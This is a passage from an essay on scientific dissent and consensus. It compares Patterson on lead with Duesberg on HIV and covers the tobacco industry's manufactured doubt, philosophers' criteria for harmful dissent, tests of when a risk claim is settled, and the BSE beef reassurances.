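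Azoulay and colleagues found that after a star scientist died, outsiders, meaning scientists who had never written a paper with the star, published more in the star's subfield. The star's former co-authors published 20.7 per cent less there. Total output in the subfield rose by about 5 per cent, which could have been chance. Outsiders published about 38 per cent more papers that ended up in the most-cited 1 per cent, but there was no clear change in how many they published in the bottom three quarters. Most of these outsiders had done little or no work in the subfield before, and they drew on more recent research.

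The stars had not kept these people out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Consistent with this, outsiders' output rose by about 13 per cent when the star had an above-average citation record for the group, and only about 4 per cent otherwise. Growth also appeared weaker where the star's surviving co-authors held influential posts, but the economists treat these comparisons only as correlations.

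The design is strong, because the timing of a death, especially a sudden one, has little to do with the state of a research topic. But the study did not measure dissent. The newcomers mostly worked on the subfield's main questions, and a separate measure suggested that they rarely displaced earlier work. They also published no more in total than before, so they moved effort from other topics. A prominent scientist can therefore influence who studies a question without silencing anyone. This delays the correction of mistakes only if the people who stay away had corrections to offer.

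### Clair Patterson and lead

In the 1950s the American geochemist Clair Patterson used lead in meteorites to work out that the earth is about 4.55 billion years old. Lead from the air, the water and people's skin kept contaminating his samples, so he built an exceptionally clean laboratory at the California Institute of Technology. He came to suspect that contamination had also made other scientists' measurements of natural lead levels wrong.

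The accepted view of lead came largely from Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist at the University of Cincinnati whose laboratory had the backing of companies that made leaded petrol. Kehoe had found lead even in people who lived far from industry, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural. He also held that lead did no harm below a certain level, and that anyone who disagreed had to produce evidence of illness.

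In 1965 Patterson published a paper arguing that Americans had about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. Kehoe, who reviewed it for the journal, thought Patterson was ignorant of biology but recommended publication so that readers could see the faults for themselves.

Patterson then lost funding from the US Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. In 1971 the National Research Council, which advises the American government, left him off its panel on lead in the air. The evidence that his views lost him the funding is mainly the timing. His absence from the panel is hard to explain on scientific grounds, since he was the leading expert on measuring lead.

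He carried on with other funding. In 1969 he and two colleagues reported that lead in Greenland's snow had increased about 200-fold since ancient times, with the steepest rise after 1940. The council appointed him to a later panel, whose report includes his long minority statement calling for immediate controls. The United States began phasing out leaded petrol in the mid-1970s, and the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990.

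### Peter Duesberg and HIV

Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, was an authority on retroviruses, the family to which HIV belongs. In 1987 he argued that HIV was harmless and could not cause AIDS. He later blamed recreational drugs and AZT, the first AIDS drug. One of his early objections, a reasonable one, was that patients were losing huge numbers of immune cells but researchers could find the virus in only a small fraction of them. *Science* printed his case in 1988 alongside a reply from three leading researchers. The National Institutes of Health later declined to renew a large grant that had supported his work.

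If Duesberg was right, people who used the drugs but did not have HIV should have developed AIDS too. In 1993 Martin Schechter and colleagues reported on 715 gay men in Vancouver whom they had followed for years. All 136 cases of AIDS occurred among the 365 men with HIV, though many of the 350 without it had also used drugs. In 1995 Sarah Darby and colleagues published death rates for British men with severe haemophilia, who received the same kinds of clotting products whether or not they had HIV. About 8 in 1,000 of those without HIV died each year from 1985 to 1992. Among those with HIV, the annual rate had reached 81 in 1,000 by the end of that period.

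AZT could not have started an epidemic that doctors had recognized six years before the drug went on sale. When combinations of antiviral drugs came into use in 1996, American AIDS deaths fell by almost half within about a year, but Duesberg did not change his mind.

In 2000, Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, invited Duesberg and other dissenters to join an AIDS advisory panel alongside mainstream scientists. His government was slow to provide antiviral drugs. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard compared the number of people treated between 2000 and 2005 with the number a feasible programme could have reached, and estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths. Nicoli Nattrass, an economist in Cape Town, used the faster programme in the Western Cape province as her comparison and estimated about 343,000 preventable deaths between 1999 and 2007. Both figures depend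 on assumptions about how quickly a willing government could have distributed the drugs. They also don't measure how much of the delay was due to Duesberg, since Mbeki had other advisers and his own suspicions of drug companies.

### What observers could have seen at the time

| | Patterson by about 1970 | Duesberg by about 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Geochemist, no training in toxicology | Leading retrovirus researcher |
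| Treatment | Lost funding and a panel seat | Lost a major grant |
| New evidence | Measurements of sea water and polar ice | Mostly reinterpretation of others' work |
| Tests of the claim | Lead in ice rose along with industry | Drug users without HIV did not develop AIDS |
| Basis of the majority view | Largely one laboratory with industry money | Many groups using different methods |

Anyone who judged the two men by their credentials would have trusted the wrong one. Outsiders sometimes notice an error that specialists share, as the aerosol scientists did when they disputed the World Health Organization's position on airborne spread of COVID-19. The two men's treatment and behavior don't show which one was right either. Funders withdrew from both, and both were combative and accused opponents of serving commercial interests.

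The evidence was a better way to tell Patterson and Duesberg apart. Patterson tested his claim with measurements that could have proved him wrong, and other laboratories got similarly low readings once they learned to keep their samples clean. Duesberg complained, fairly, that he could not get money to test his own hypothesis, but other researchers tested it and it failed. The source of the majority's evidence also mattered. An official in 1965 could see, without understanding geochemistry, that companies selling leaded petrol had paid for much of the evidence that lead was safe.

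In 1965, Patterson had strong evidence that people were absorbing unnatural amounts of lead, but much less evidence that those amounts made them ill. Good evidence that low doses impair children's intelligence came mostly from other researchers, from the late 1970s onwards. The fair response in 1965 was to accept his point about contamination and fund studies of its effects on health. Duesberg's questions also deserved a reply in 1987, but they had received one by the time he joined Mbeki's panel.

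### The tobacco industry's campaign

Patterson and Duesberg both seem to have believed what they said. In manufactured dissent, someone with an interest in the outcome pays for or promotes disagreement to delay acceptance of a finding. The standard example is the tobacco industry's campaign against the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer.

By 1953 several large studies had found far more smokers among lung cancer patients than among other people, and researchers had produced tumours by painting tobacco tar on mice. That December the heads of the main American cigarette companies met in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The next month they published a statement in more than 400 newspapers saying there was no proof that smoking caused cancer and promising to support research. They then set up a committee with a respected geneticist, Clarence Cook Little, as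 its scientific director.

The committee paid for real research, but much of it concerned heredity and other possible causes of cancer. Company spokesmen could point to this work as a sign that the question was still open, and call for more studies whenever new evidence appeared. The cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." Sales were safe as long as smokers thought experts still disagreed, so the spokesmen did not have to win the scientific argument.

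Many industry scientists had already accepted in private that smoking causes lung cancer. British tobacco researchers who toured American laboratories in 1958 reported that all but one of the people they met believed it. Internal documents became public only decades later, mainly through leaks and lawsuits, so a test that depends on knowing dissenters' private views would have been of little use in the 1950s.

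Some of the objections the tobacco industry promoted were nevertheless serious. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who also consulted for the industry, suggested that a gene might make people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered him in 1959. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers. For a gene to explain this entirely, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 50 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers carried it, for example, the rate among smokers would be only five times as high, even if nobody without the gene ever got lung cancer.

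R. A. Fisher, a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, objected that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. His objection deserved an answer regardless of who was paying him. In 1959, "Smoking and Lung Cancer: Recent Evidence and a Discussion of Some Questions" showed that if such a gene fully explained a ninefold risk of lung cancer in smokers, it would have to be at least nine times as common in smokers as in nonsmokers. After that, anyone who repeated the objection needed some evidence of a gene that much more common in smokers.

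### Criteria for harmful dissent

Philosophers have tried to find rules that would identify harmful dissent without condemning people like Patterson. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed one set in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (2015). They consider dissent from a hypothesis harmful to science if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis is likely to have severe consequences.
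2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
3. The research guards against errors that would cost producers money, at the expense of the public's safety.
4. The risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people.

The tobacco campaign meets all four. Smokers and the people around them became ill, the research behind the dissent was poor, and the companies kept their profits while others bore most of the harm.

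Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object that no account so far can reliably distinguish harmful dissent from legitimate dissent. They note that denying that HIV causes AIDS, or doubting childhood vaccines, threatens drug companies' profits, so such dissent does not meet the third condition. Climate scepticism suits oil companies but harms firms that sell renewable energy. The second condition has a different problem, because scientists often disagree about whether someone has broken a standard, and one group may see a signal where another sees noise.

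Biddle and Leuschner claim only that dissent meeting their conditions is harmful, so the counterexamples, in which harmful dissent doesn't meet them, do not strictly refute their account. But rules that miss such well-known cases would be of limited use to an official. *On Epistemically Detrimental Dissent* (2016) goes further and argues that neither a hidden agenda nor severe consequences are necessary or sufficient for dissent to be harmful. It proposes two other marks of harmful dissent, which are skewed science and the effective spread of that science to the public.

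Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021), keeps the concern about who bears the risk but drops the reference to producers. In his account, dissent is inappropriate if it has any one of three defects:

- **An illegitimate process.** The dissenting view arose, or became a basis for policy, through a politically illegitimate process, for example one that massive lobbying had distorted.
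- **Unfair risks.** Accepting the dissent would distribute the harms of a possible mistake unjustly.
- **Unworkable standards of evidence.** The dissenters' standards are too loose to separate real effects from chance, or knowingly make certain results almost impossible to obtain.

Miller illustrates the last defect with a study of maize genetically modified to produce an insecticide. In 2001 an industry researcher found that nearly all the ladybirds that ate the maize were dead after eight days. In a later experiment the researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the maize was safe for ladybirds. Miller allows a range of reasonable standards. Scientists commonly require that a result as strong as theirs would arise by chance no more than 5 per cent of the time if there were no real effect. He would accept 7 per cent in some contexts, such as testing whether a substance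 is harmful, but not 45 per cent.

The two sides may also disagree about which choice is dangerous. Duesberg said AIDS drugs were killing patients, while doctors said patients would die without them, so each side could accuse the other of imposing unfair risks. In such cases, Miller advises adopting whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge. He trusts a consensus more when its members use terms the same way, different methods support it, and people with different backgrounds and interests share it. If those conditions hold and something like money or personal investment best explains the dissent, he thinks officials may set the dissent aside.

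The fairness condition is the weakest part of this account. Critics can object that a claim may be true even if acting on it would put vulnerable people at risk. Miller replies that value judgements enter into scientific research, so flawed judgements make the resulting claims flawed too. This is sometimes true, as when a company chooses a test that is unlikely to detect harm. But a dissenting claim that fails the fairness condition could still be correct. As in Douglas's account of inductive risk, fairness mainly affects how much evidence officials should require before they act on the claim.

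### Applying the criteria to Patterson and Duesberg

Under Biddle and Leuschner's conditions, Patterson's dissent does not count as harmful, since he was more willing to risk the oil companies' money than the public's health. Duesberg's dissent does not count as harmful either, because it threatened the makers of AIDS drugs. De Melo-Martín and Intemann's objection therefore succeeds for Duesberg but not for Patterson.

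Asking whether a dissenter combines skewed science with effective publicity gives better answers. Patterson reached a wide audience, including a Senate committee in 1966, but his measurements were more careful than anyone else's. Duesberg reached a head of state, and by then he was leaving out the studies that contradicted him. An official would still need help to apply this test. Kehoe thought Patterson's reasoning was badly skewed, and judging whether Kehoe was right takes the same expertise as judging the original dispute.

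Applying Miller's conditions to both men also gives plausible results. The majority view on lead looks weak by his standards, because so much of the evidence came from a single source with a commercial interest. In an earlier review, Miller imagined a unanimous consensus that passive smoking is harmless, based entirely on studies paid for by tobacco companies, and argued that it could easily be false. The 1965 consensus on lead was close to that case. If Patterson's view had been adopted and turned out to be wrong, much of the cost would have fallen on the companies that made leaded petrol and the motorists who bought it, which does not seem unjust.

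Duesberg fails the fairness condition if the consensus on HIV rested on knowledge, as the variety of evidence from different countries strongly suggested. The other two conditions are less decisive. It is debatable whether the process was illegitimate, because Mbeki was an elected president who consulted both sides. Duesberg's standards might count as unworkable, since it became hard to imagine a result he would accept, but he never said that nothing could change his mind.

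Miller attributes Duesberg's dissent to his personal investment in the theory and the political support he attracted, though Miller says he lacks the space to present the evidence. That explanation needs care because Patterson was also deeply invested in his theory, and an opponent in 1965 could have dismissed him the same way. A dissenter's motives are informative only after someone has examined the dissenter's evidence and found that it does not account for the belief.

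### Giving dissent an answer

De Melo-Martín and Intemann worry that efforts to single out bad dissent will silence good dissent too, and that demands for a united scientific front set too high a bar for action. Miller agrees that it may often be better to address the causes of harmful dissent than to target the dissenters. Silencing dissent can also hurt the majority. Miller cites the philosopher Finnur Dellsén, who argues that complete agreement is suspicious because coercion or groupthink may explain it better than knowledge does. A few visible dissenters show that people in the field can disagree in public.

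A dissenting scientist may deserve a published reply, a grant, or a decisive say over policy, and each requires a stronger case than the one before. Much of the difficulty comes from treating these as a single choice between accepting dissent and suppressing it. A reply takes little effort, so a competent expert who raises an unanswered objection, as Fisher and Duesberg did, should get one. If the objection is testable and much depends on it, funders should pay for the test, preferably with money from people who have no stake in the result. An official should require much stronger evidence before following a dissenter's advice on treatment or regulation, because a mistake would harm other people.

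Once scientists have answered an objection well, the dissenter has to bring something new. Patterson did so with the Greenland ice. The tobacco companies mostly called for further research, and Duesberg repeated his case after the haemophilia figures had contradicted it. When a dissenter brings nothing new, scientists can refer people to the earlier answer instead of repeating the debate, provided that the answer is public and addresses the strongest form of the objection.

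## Conditions a risk claim should meet before it is called settled

Showing that a question is closed takes more than answering dissenters. Philosophers of science have proposed tests that an outsider can apply to a consensus without repeating the research. Risk analysts have asked how reliable a safety argument must be when a mistake would be disastrous. An official who wants to call a risk settled needs to consider both.

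### Knowledge as the best explanation of agreement

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller argues that an outsider who cannot judge the evidence for a claim can still ask why the experts agree on it. If the best explanation is that they know the claim is true, their agreement is a reason to believe it. The same kind of reasoning leads you to conclude that there is a mouse in the kitchen when nothing else explains the squeaking, the chewed cheese and the small hole under the cupboard so well.

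Miller wants to rule out three other explanations. The experts may have been lucky, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped watch. They may share a bias or misleading evidence that they are unlikely to notice. Or they may have agreed for some other purpose, as the geneticists did when they hid their differences over radiation. He thinks knowledge is the best explanation when a consensus meets three conditions:

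- **Shared standards.** The experts mean the same thing by their key terms and accept the same standards of evidence. Miller's example of failure is a 1994 United Nations document on population, which left terms such as "reproductive rights" open to different readings.
- **Converging evidence.** Different kinds of evidence all appear to support the claim, and the experts are not ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
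- **Social diversity.** The agreement includes people with different backgrounds, employers and interests.

A consensus can meet these conditions to varying degrees. If it meets them poorly, the claim may still be true, but the agreement gives an outsider no extra reason to believe it.

The history of stomach ulcers shows that diversity alone is not enough. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, most doctors and researchers thought that excess acid caused ulcers. Miller gives three unrelated reasons why this mistake lasted. A prominent scientist's 1954 paper seemed to refute the rival theory that bacteria caused ulcers. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. And drug companies had little interest in a theory that would replace years of antacids with a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to support the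 bacterial theory, and he and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for their work.

Different groups can therefore reach the same wrong answer for different bad reasons, so Miller also looks at the evidence. He requires only that it *appear* to converge, because scientists have no agreed method for weighing different kinds of evidence, such as animal studies and hospital records. This makes the condition easier to apply but weaker. The supporters of the bacterial theory had low status, so someone who read only the leading researchers in the 1960s might have thought all the evidence pointed to acid.

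### Vickers's 95 per cent test

Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, proposes a test that does not require looking at the evidence. He counts a claim as an established fact if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95 per cent of its members would call the claim a scientific fact and be willing to state it without hedging. He says no claim that met these criteria has ever been overturned.

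Vickers intends the test to be sufficient but not necessary, so a claim that fails it may still be a fact. He also applies it to narrow statements. In *Don’t we all believe in scientific facts?*, his reply to three reviewers, he points out that "smoking causes cancer" passes even though researchers still disagree about how to classify cancers.

Nearly all physicists in the nineteenth century accepted classical physics, yet parts of it turned out to be false. Vickers answers this apparent counterexample by saying that these physicists were a small group of wealthy men from a few Western countries, so they did not meet his diversity condition. He adds that he can make his standard as strict as he likes, since he offers only a sufficient condition. That is fair, but a strict standard makes it less impressive that no claim meeting it has been overturned. A standard that excludes the physics of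 the 1890s probably excludes most other early science too, and recent claims have had less time to be overturned.

Even a long record with no overturned claims could not show that the chance of error is as low as one in a million. If 300 claims had passed Vickers's test and each had a 1 per cent chance of being overturned by now, all 300 would still survive about one time in 20. A clean run of safety tests on an AI model has the same kind of limit. This matters for dangers so severe that even a very small chance of them is worth preventing.

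Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether a claim meets these conditions. In *Science evaluation and future‑proof science*, Mößner (2023) objects that Vickers doesn't say how much diversity is enough, and that a mix of genders and nationalities doesn't guarantee a mix of perspectives. Vickers suggests checking whether specialists still debate the claim at conferences and in journals, but Mößner doubts that a layperson would know which conferences matter. She also thinks he trusts peer review and publication counts too much.

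Vickers replies that an AI chatbot can now list the relevant conferences, and in one case its list matched his own. He concedes that it is often still hard to tell whether agreement exceeds 95 per cent. He wants a dedicated institute to survey scientists, much as he and his colleagues did on COVID-19.

### Agreement that comes from selection

A field can also reach 95 per cent agreement because of who joins it. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 scientists read the early arguments that a new food dye damages nerves. Of the 200 who find the arguments convincing, 100 go on to study the dye. Only 4 of the other 800 do, because the rest see nothing worth studying. The field then has 104 members, and 96 per cent of them think the dye is dangerous, although four fifths of the scientists who read the arguments did not find them convincing.

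Selection can produce false reassurance in the same way. If the dye's manufacturer hires most of the specialists, and people who think the dye is dangerous don't want to work there, nearly all the specialists may consider it safe.

Vickers uses common sense to exclude groups like the flat-earth community, whose members agree about the earth's shape but obviously lack diverse perspectives. Common sense helps less with the dye researchers. Even if they came from forty countries, published in respected journals and included as many women as men, the survey would still miss everyone who read the arguments and left the field.

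A field may agree strongly because people who disagreed left it. Its view can still be right, since the people who stayed may be the ones who understood the evidence best. An outsider cannot tell whether that is the case by counting how many members agree, so it helps to ask scientists in neighbouring fields who have studied the arguments, and people who left the field, what they concluded and why.

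### How many independent experts there are

Experts who share training, data or employers tend to make the same mistakes. A standard statistical formula shows how much this reduces the value of having many experts. Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity, each with an error whose variance, or typical squared size, is σ². The correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes exactly the same error.

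The variance of the experts' average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If m experts made completely unrelated errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts who would be as accurate as the actual group:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 experts and ρ = 0.2, this is 100/20.8, or about 4.8.

| Number of experts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
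|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

A group of experts, however large, provides no more information than 1/ρ independent experts, where ρ is the correlation between any two experts' errors. When ρ is 0.2, even a million experts provide no more information than five independent ones.

The errors of the toxicologists studying solvent Q could easily have a correlation of 0.2. This would happen if they all relied on the same rat study and its flaws accounted for a fifth of the variance in each person's error. Ten more toxicologists who used that study would make the group equivalent to 4.82 independent experts, up from 4.81. Ten epidemiologists who used hospital records instead, and whose errors were unrelated to the toxicologists', would add about 3.6, even if their errors also had a correlation of 0.2 with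 one another.

The formula is a rough guide because it assumes that all experts are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated. Researchers can estimate ρ from the experts' answers to many similar questions whose correct answers are now known, but they can rarely do this for disasters that have not happened.

Correlation is also not always bad. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that a second expert's agreement adds support only if that expert reached the view at least partly independently, so a guru's obedient followers add no support to the guru's opinion. Miller objects that discussion makes experts less independent but can also improve their judgement. The formula can account for both effects. If discussion among the 100 experts halved the typical size of their errors but raised ρ from 0.2 to 0.8, their average would be about as accurate as before. If discussion made everyone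 agree without reducing their errors, the average would be less accurate.

### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

For some dangers, the chance that the experts have made a mistake matters more than the probability they calculated. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, so the overall probability also depends on the chance that the argument is unsound.

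Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is unsound, and that the catastrophe would then also have one chance in a thousand. The calculation is

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The overall probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. It would still be about one in a million if the report had given a figure of one in a trillion.

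Assuming a one in a thousand chance that a paper has a serious flaw is not too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite research estimating that between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher. Smaller errors are more common. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of statistical results contained errors. Most were rounding or copying errors, and many would not change a conclusion.

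Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds:

- **Theory.** In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which produces additional heat.
- **Model.** The designers of a 1954 nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.
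- **Calculation.** NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Small chances of error also add up. An argument with 30 steps, each with one chance in 10,000 of being wrong, has about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing a mistake.

A second argument can reduce the problem if it is independent of the first, but, as with correlated experts, it helps much less if the same mistake can defeat both. If each argument has one chance in a thousand of being unsound, and they are independent, the chance that both are unsound is one in a million. With the other figures unchanged, the overall probability of catastrophe falls to about two in a billion. If both arguments also share an assumption that has one chance in 10,000 of being false, that probability rises to about one in ten million.

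The weakest part of this method is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that we often have very little idea what it is. In the example, reducing P(X|not A) from one in a thousand to one in a million would lower the overall probability from one in a million to two in a billion. The method therefore cannot show that a danger is large, but it shows that an estimate of one in a billion is too confident unless someone can justify a very low P(X|not A).

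Estimates of very small probabilities are sometimes reliable. Lottery operators know the odds of winning because they understand the mechanism and can check it against millions of tickets. Estimates for new experiments are less certain. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) points out that when experts estimate a very low chance of disaster, the chance that their estimate is wrong will be much higher than the estimate itself.

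The formula also applies to predictions of disaster. Suppose a scientist calculates that a harm is 99.9 per cent certain, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the harm would be only 20 per cent likely. The overall probability is then about 92 per cent, so the scientist could still call the harm very likely, but not certain. Estimates in the middle of the range change much less, because an extra chance of one in a million barely changes an estimate of 10 per cent.

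### When precautions are worth their cost

Officials often have to decide before they can answer the factual question. Let p be the probability of harm without a precaution, L the loss if the harm happens, and C the cost of the precaution. To keep things simple, suppose the precaution would prevent the harm completely. Keeping it costs C, while dropping it costs p × L on average. Dropping it therefore pays only if

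p × L < C, or equivalently p < C/L

If the precaution would prevent only half of the expected loss, we should halve L. People who dislike risk would also consider a small chance of a huge loss worse than a certain loss of the same average size, so they would want a lower p before they dropped the precaution.

In the town with Q in its water, the straight-line estimate was 100 extra cancers and the other estimate was one. If the town values preventing each cancer at $5 million, the expected loss is $500 million on the first estimate and $5 million on the second. A $2 million filter is worth buying on either estimate, so the town can install it without waiting for the toxicologists to agree.

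At $50 million, the filter is worth buying only if the straight-line estimate is right. A town that considers both estimates equally likely should still buy it, because the average expected loss is $252.5 million. But it should first look for a quick test that would show which estimate is right. Half the time, the test would show that the town can skip the filter, which would save $50 million but allow one more cancer, for a net gain of $45 million. The town could therefore justify paying up to $22.5 million for the test, if the result came soon enough.

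A tiny probability of error can also change the decision. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and, according to a safety report, has a one in a billion chance of happening. The expected loss is $1,000, so a precaution costing $100,000 looks wasteful. If allowing for the chance that the report's argument is unsound raises the probability to one in a million, the expected loss is $1 million and the precaution is worth ten times its cost.

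The larger the possible loss, the lower its probability must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that people in public debates, including experts, often forget this. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests that a danger to the whole human species should meet a standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which he estimates at about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He concludes that those who want to dismiss such a danger have a much heavier burden of proof than those who want to take it seriously.

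Price is right that a severe danger deserves attention before anyone has established it. But declaring a danger proven requires stronger evidence than taking it seriously does. Precautions can also do serious harm, and sometimes people die as a result. In South Africa, many patients died for lack of AIDS drugs, though holding the drugs back because they might be toxic could have looked like a precaution.

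A common objection is that this reasoning would let anyone justify any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a disaster so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the money. Price replies that we should rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. Ord and colleagues discuss the fear that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody has a plausible mechanism for this, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out.

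This answer works well for pencils but is less helpful when a danger has a plausible, untested mechanism, because then the two possibilities may not cancel out and p is mostly guesswork. In such cases, it makes more sense to pay for research and cheap precautions first than to base a very expensive decision on a guess multiplied by an enormous number.

Officials can therefore use the inequality to decide when to act, but not to establish what is true. Vickers also accepts that a government that must act quickly may have to rely on the view that currently seems most likely to be right.

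### Five conditions

The five conditions below combine these writers' arguments with the evidence in earlier sections. None of the writers offers a single test for deciding when a risk is settled, and no scientific body has adopted these conditions.

1. **A precise claim.** The speaker states the harm, its probability or size, the people exposed and the period. "Q is safe" is too vague, but "Q at its present level will cause no more than two extra cancers in the town over a lifetime" is precise enough to check. Vickers learned how much wording matters when he tried out his survey. According to Coda Story, one pilot question led colleagues to argue about whether grass really has a colour, and the answers were nearly worthless.
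2. **Independent support.** Nearly all competent experts agree, and their agreement rests on several kinds of evidence that the same mistake could not easily undermine. The experts also have different employers and interests.
3. **Dissent answered in public.** Someone has published a good reply to the strongest objection, and critics can respond without losing their jobs or grants. The critics need not be persuaded. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team assess a danger while a second team tries to demonstrate it, with several rounds of criticism.
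4. **A small enough chance that the argument fails.** The claim remains true to the evidence after the experts allow for mistakes in their theory, model and calculations. If officials want to drop a precaution, the overall probability of harm must also be below C/L.
5. **A stated trigger for reopening.** The speaker says in advance what evidence would reopen the question and who will look for it. Otherwise an error can last a long time. For example, one particle collider ran for five years on a flawed safety argument before two researchers noticed the problem.

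The conditions apply to both reassurance and alarm. With Q, a minister might declare that the solvent will cause no more than two extra cancers, and an activist might declare that it will cause about 100:

| Condition | "No more than two extra cancers" | "About 100 extra cancers" |
|---|---|---|
| Precise claim | Met | Met |
| Independent support | Not met: no low-dose data, and experts disagree | Not met, for the same reasons |
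| Dissent answered | Not met: nobody has refuted the straight line | Not met: nobody has refuted the steeper curve |
| Argument unlikely to fail | Not met: the choice of curve may be wrong | Not met, for the same reason |
| Trigger for reopening | For example, a low-dose study finds a risk near 1 in 1,000 | For example, a study able to detect that risk finds none |

Both declarations are therefore premature. The toxicologists could still settle a narrower claim, such as that Q causes liver cancer in rats at high doses.

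Reassurances and warnings differ mainly in how much certainty they need. If a disaster would be very harmful and the precautions are cheap, an official can justify dropping them only if the probability of disaster is extremely low. A warning may need much less certainty. The claim that a dam has at least a 5 per cent chance of failing within ten years could be settled, and may be enough to justify repairs, even if the claim that the dam will fail is not settled. Anyone who makes the stronger claim still has to support it, however good the reasons for the repairs.

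### Where the conditions are too strict

A declaration is incomplete, but not premature, if all it lacks is a trigger, meaning a statement of what evidence would reopen the question. Some well-established facts are usually stated without one, such as the fact that smoking causes cancer. A trigger matters most for recent claims and for reassurances that lead people to stop looking for evidence.

Independent support is sometimes unnecessary when people can observe the answer directly. Vickers notes that we can use satellites to watch the continents drift, so we no longer need to ask how diverse geologists are. Similarly, if an inspector finds a crack through the main support of a bridge, three engineers can settle that the bridge is unsafe by confirming the crack, without waiting for a large international community to agree.

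A reassurance about an extreme danger may never meet the fourth condition. If a disaster would kill billions of people, there may be no argument reliable enough to bring its probability below C/L, even if the danger is not real. Requiring every new experiment to meet that standard could block useful research for no benefit. A government may reasonably decide to go ahead, but it should say that it has accepted a small and poorly understood risk, not that scientists have ruled it out.

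Warnings about events that have never happened face a similar difficulty. Researchers have no independent observations of such events, so a true warning may stay unsettled until it is too late to act on it. The decision rule keeps this from being a serious fault, because officials can take precautions before a claim is settled. Someone giving such a warning can make a case for action by showing that the danger is plausible and that the precaution costs less than the expected loss.

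## Past declarations that failed and declarations that held

We can roughly check the five conditions against historical cases if we judge each declaration by what people knew at the time. Officials told the public that British beef was safe, that COVID-19 was not airborne and that American nuclear reactors carried very little risk, and later withdrew or revised each statement. In 1976 the US government warned of a flu pandemic that never came. Physicists' assurances about the Large Hadron Collider, and the finding that vaccines do not cause autism, have held up so far.

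### British beef and BSE

In 1986, vets in Britain identified a new brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. It made the animals stagger and always killed them. The probable source was feed containing the remains of cattle and sheep. In spring 1988, ministers asked a working party under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood to advise on the risks to animals and people, and the government banned the feed from July.

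Southwood's group had no direct evidence about people. A human form of the disease might take decades to appear, so the absence of patients was weak evidence of safety. The group relied largely on an analogy with scrapie, a similar disease that British sheep had carried for more than 200 years with no sign that it harmed people who ate them. In February 1989, as ministers told the UK Parliament, the group concluded that the risk to humans appeared remote. The group added in its report that if it was wrong, the implications would be extremely serious.

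Official statements soon omitted that warning. The BSE Inquiry, led by Lord Phillips, reported in 2000 that the government had spent ten years telling people that there was no evidence BSE could infect humans, that it was most unlikely to pose any risk to them, and that beef was safe to eat. Southwood's report supported "most unlikely". "No evidence" was accurate but uninformative, because no study could have found human cases so early. Calling beef "safe" presented a provisional judgement as fact.

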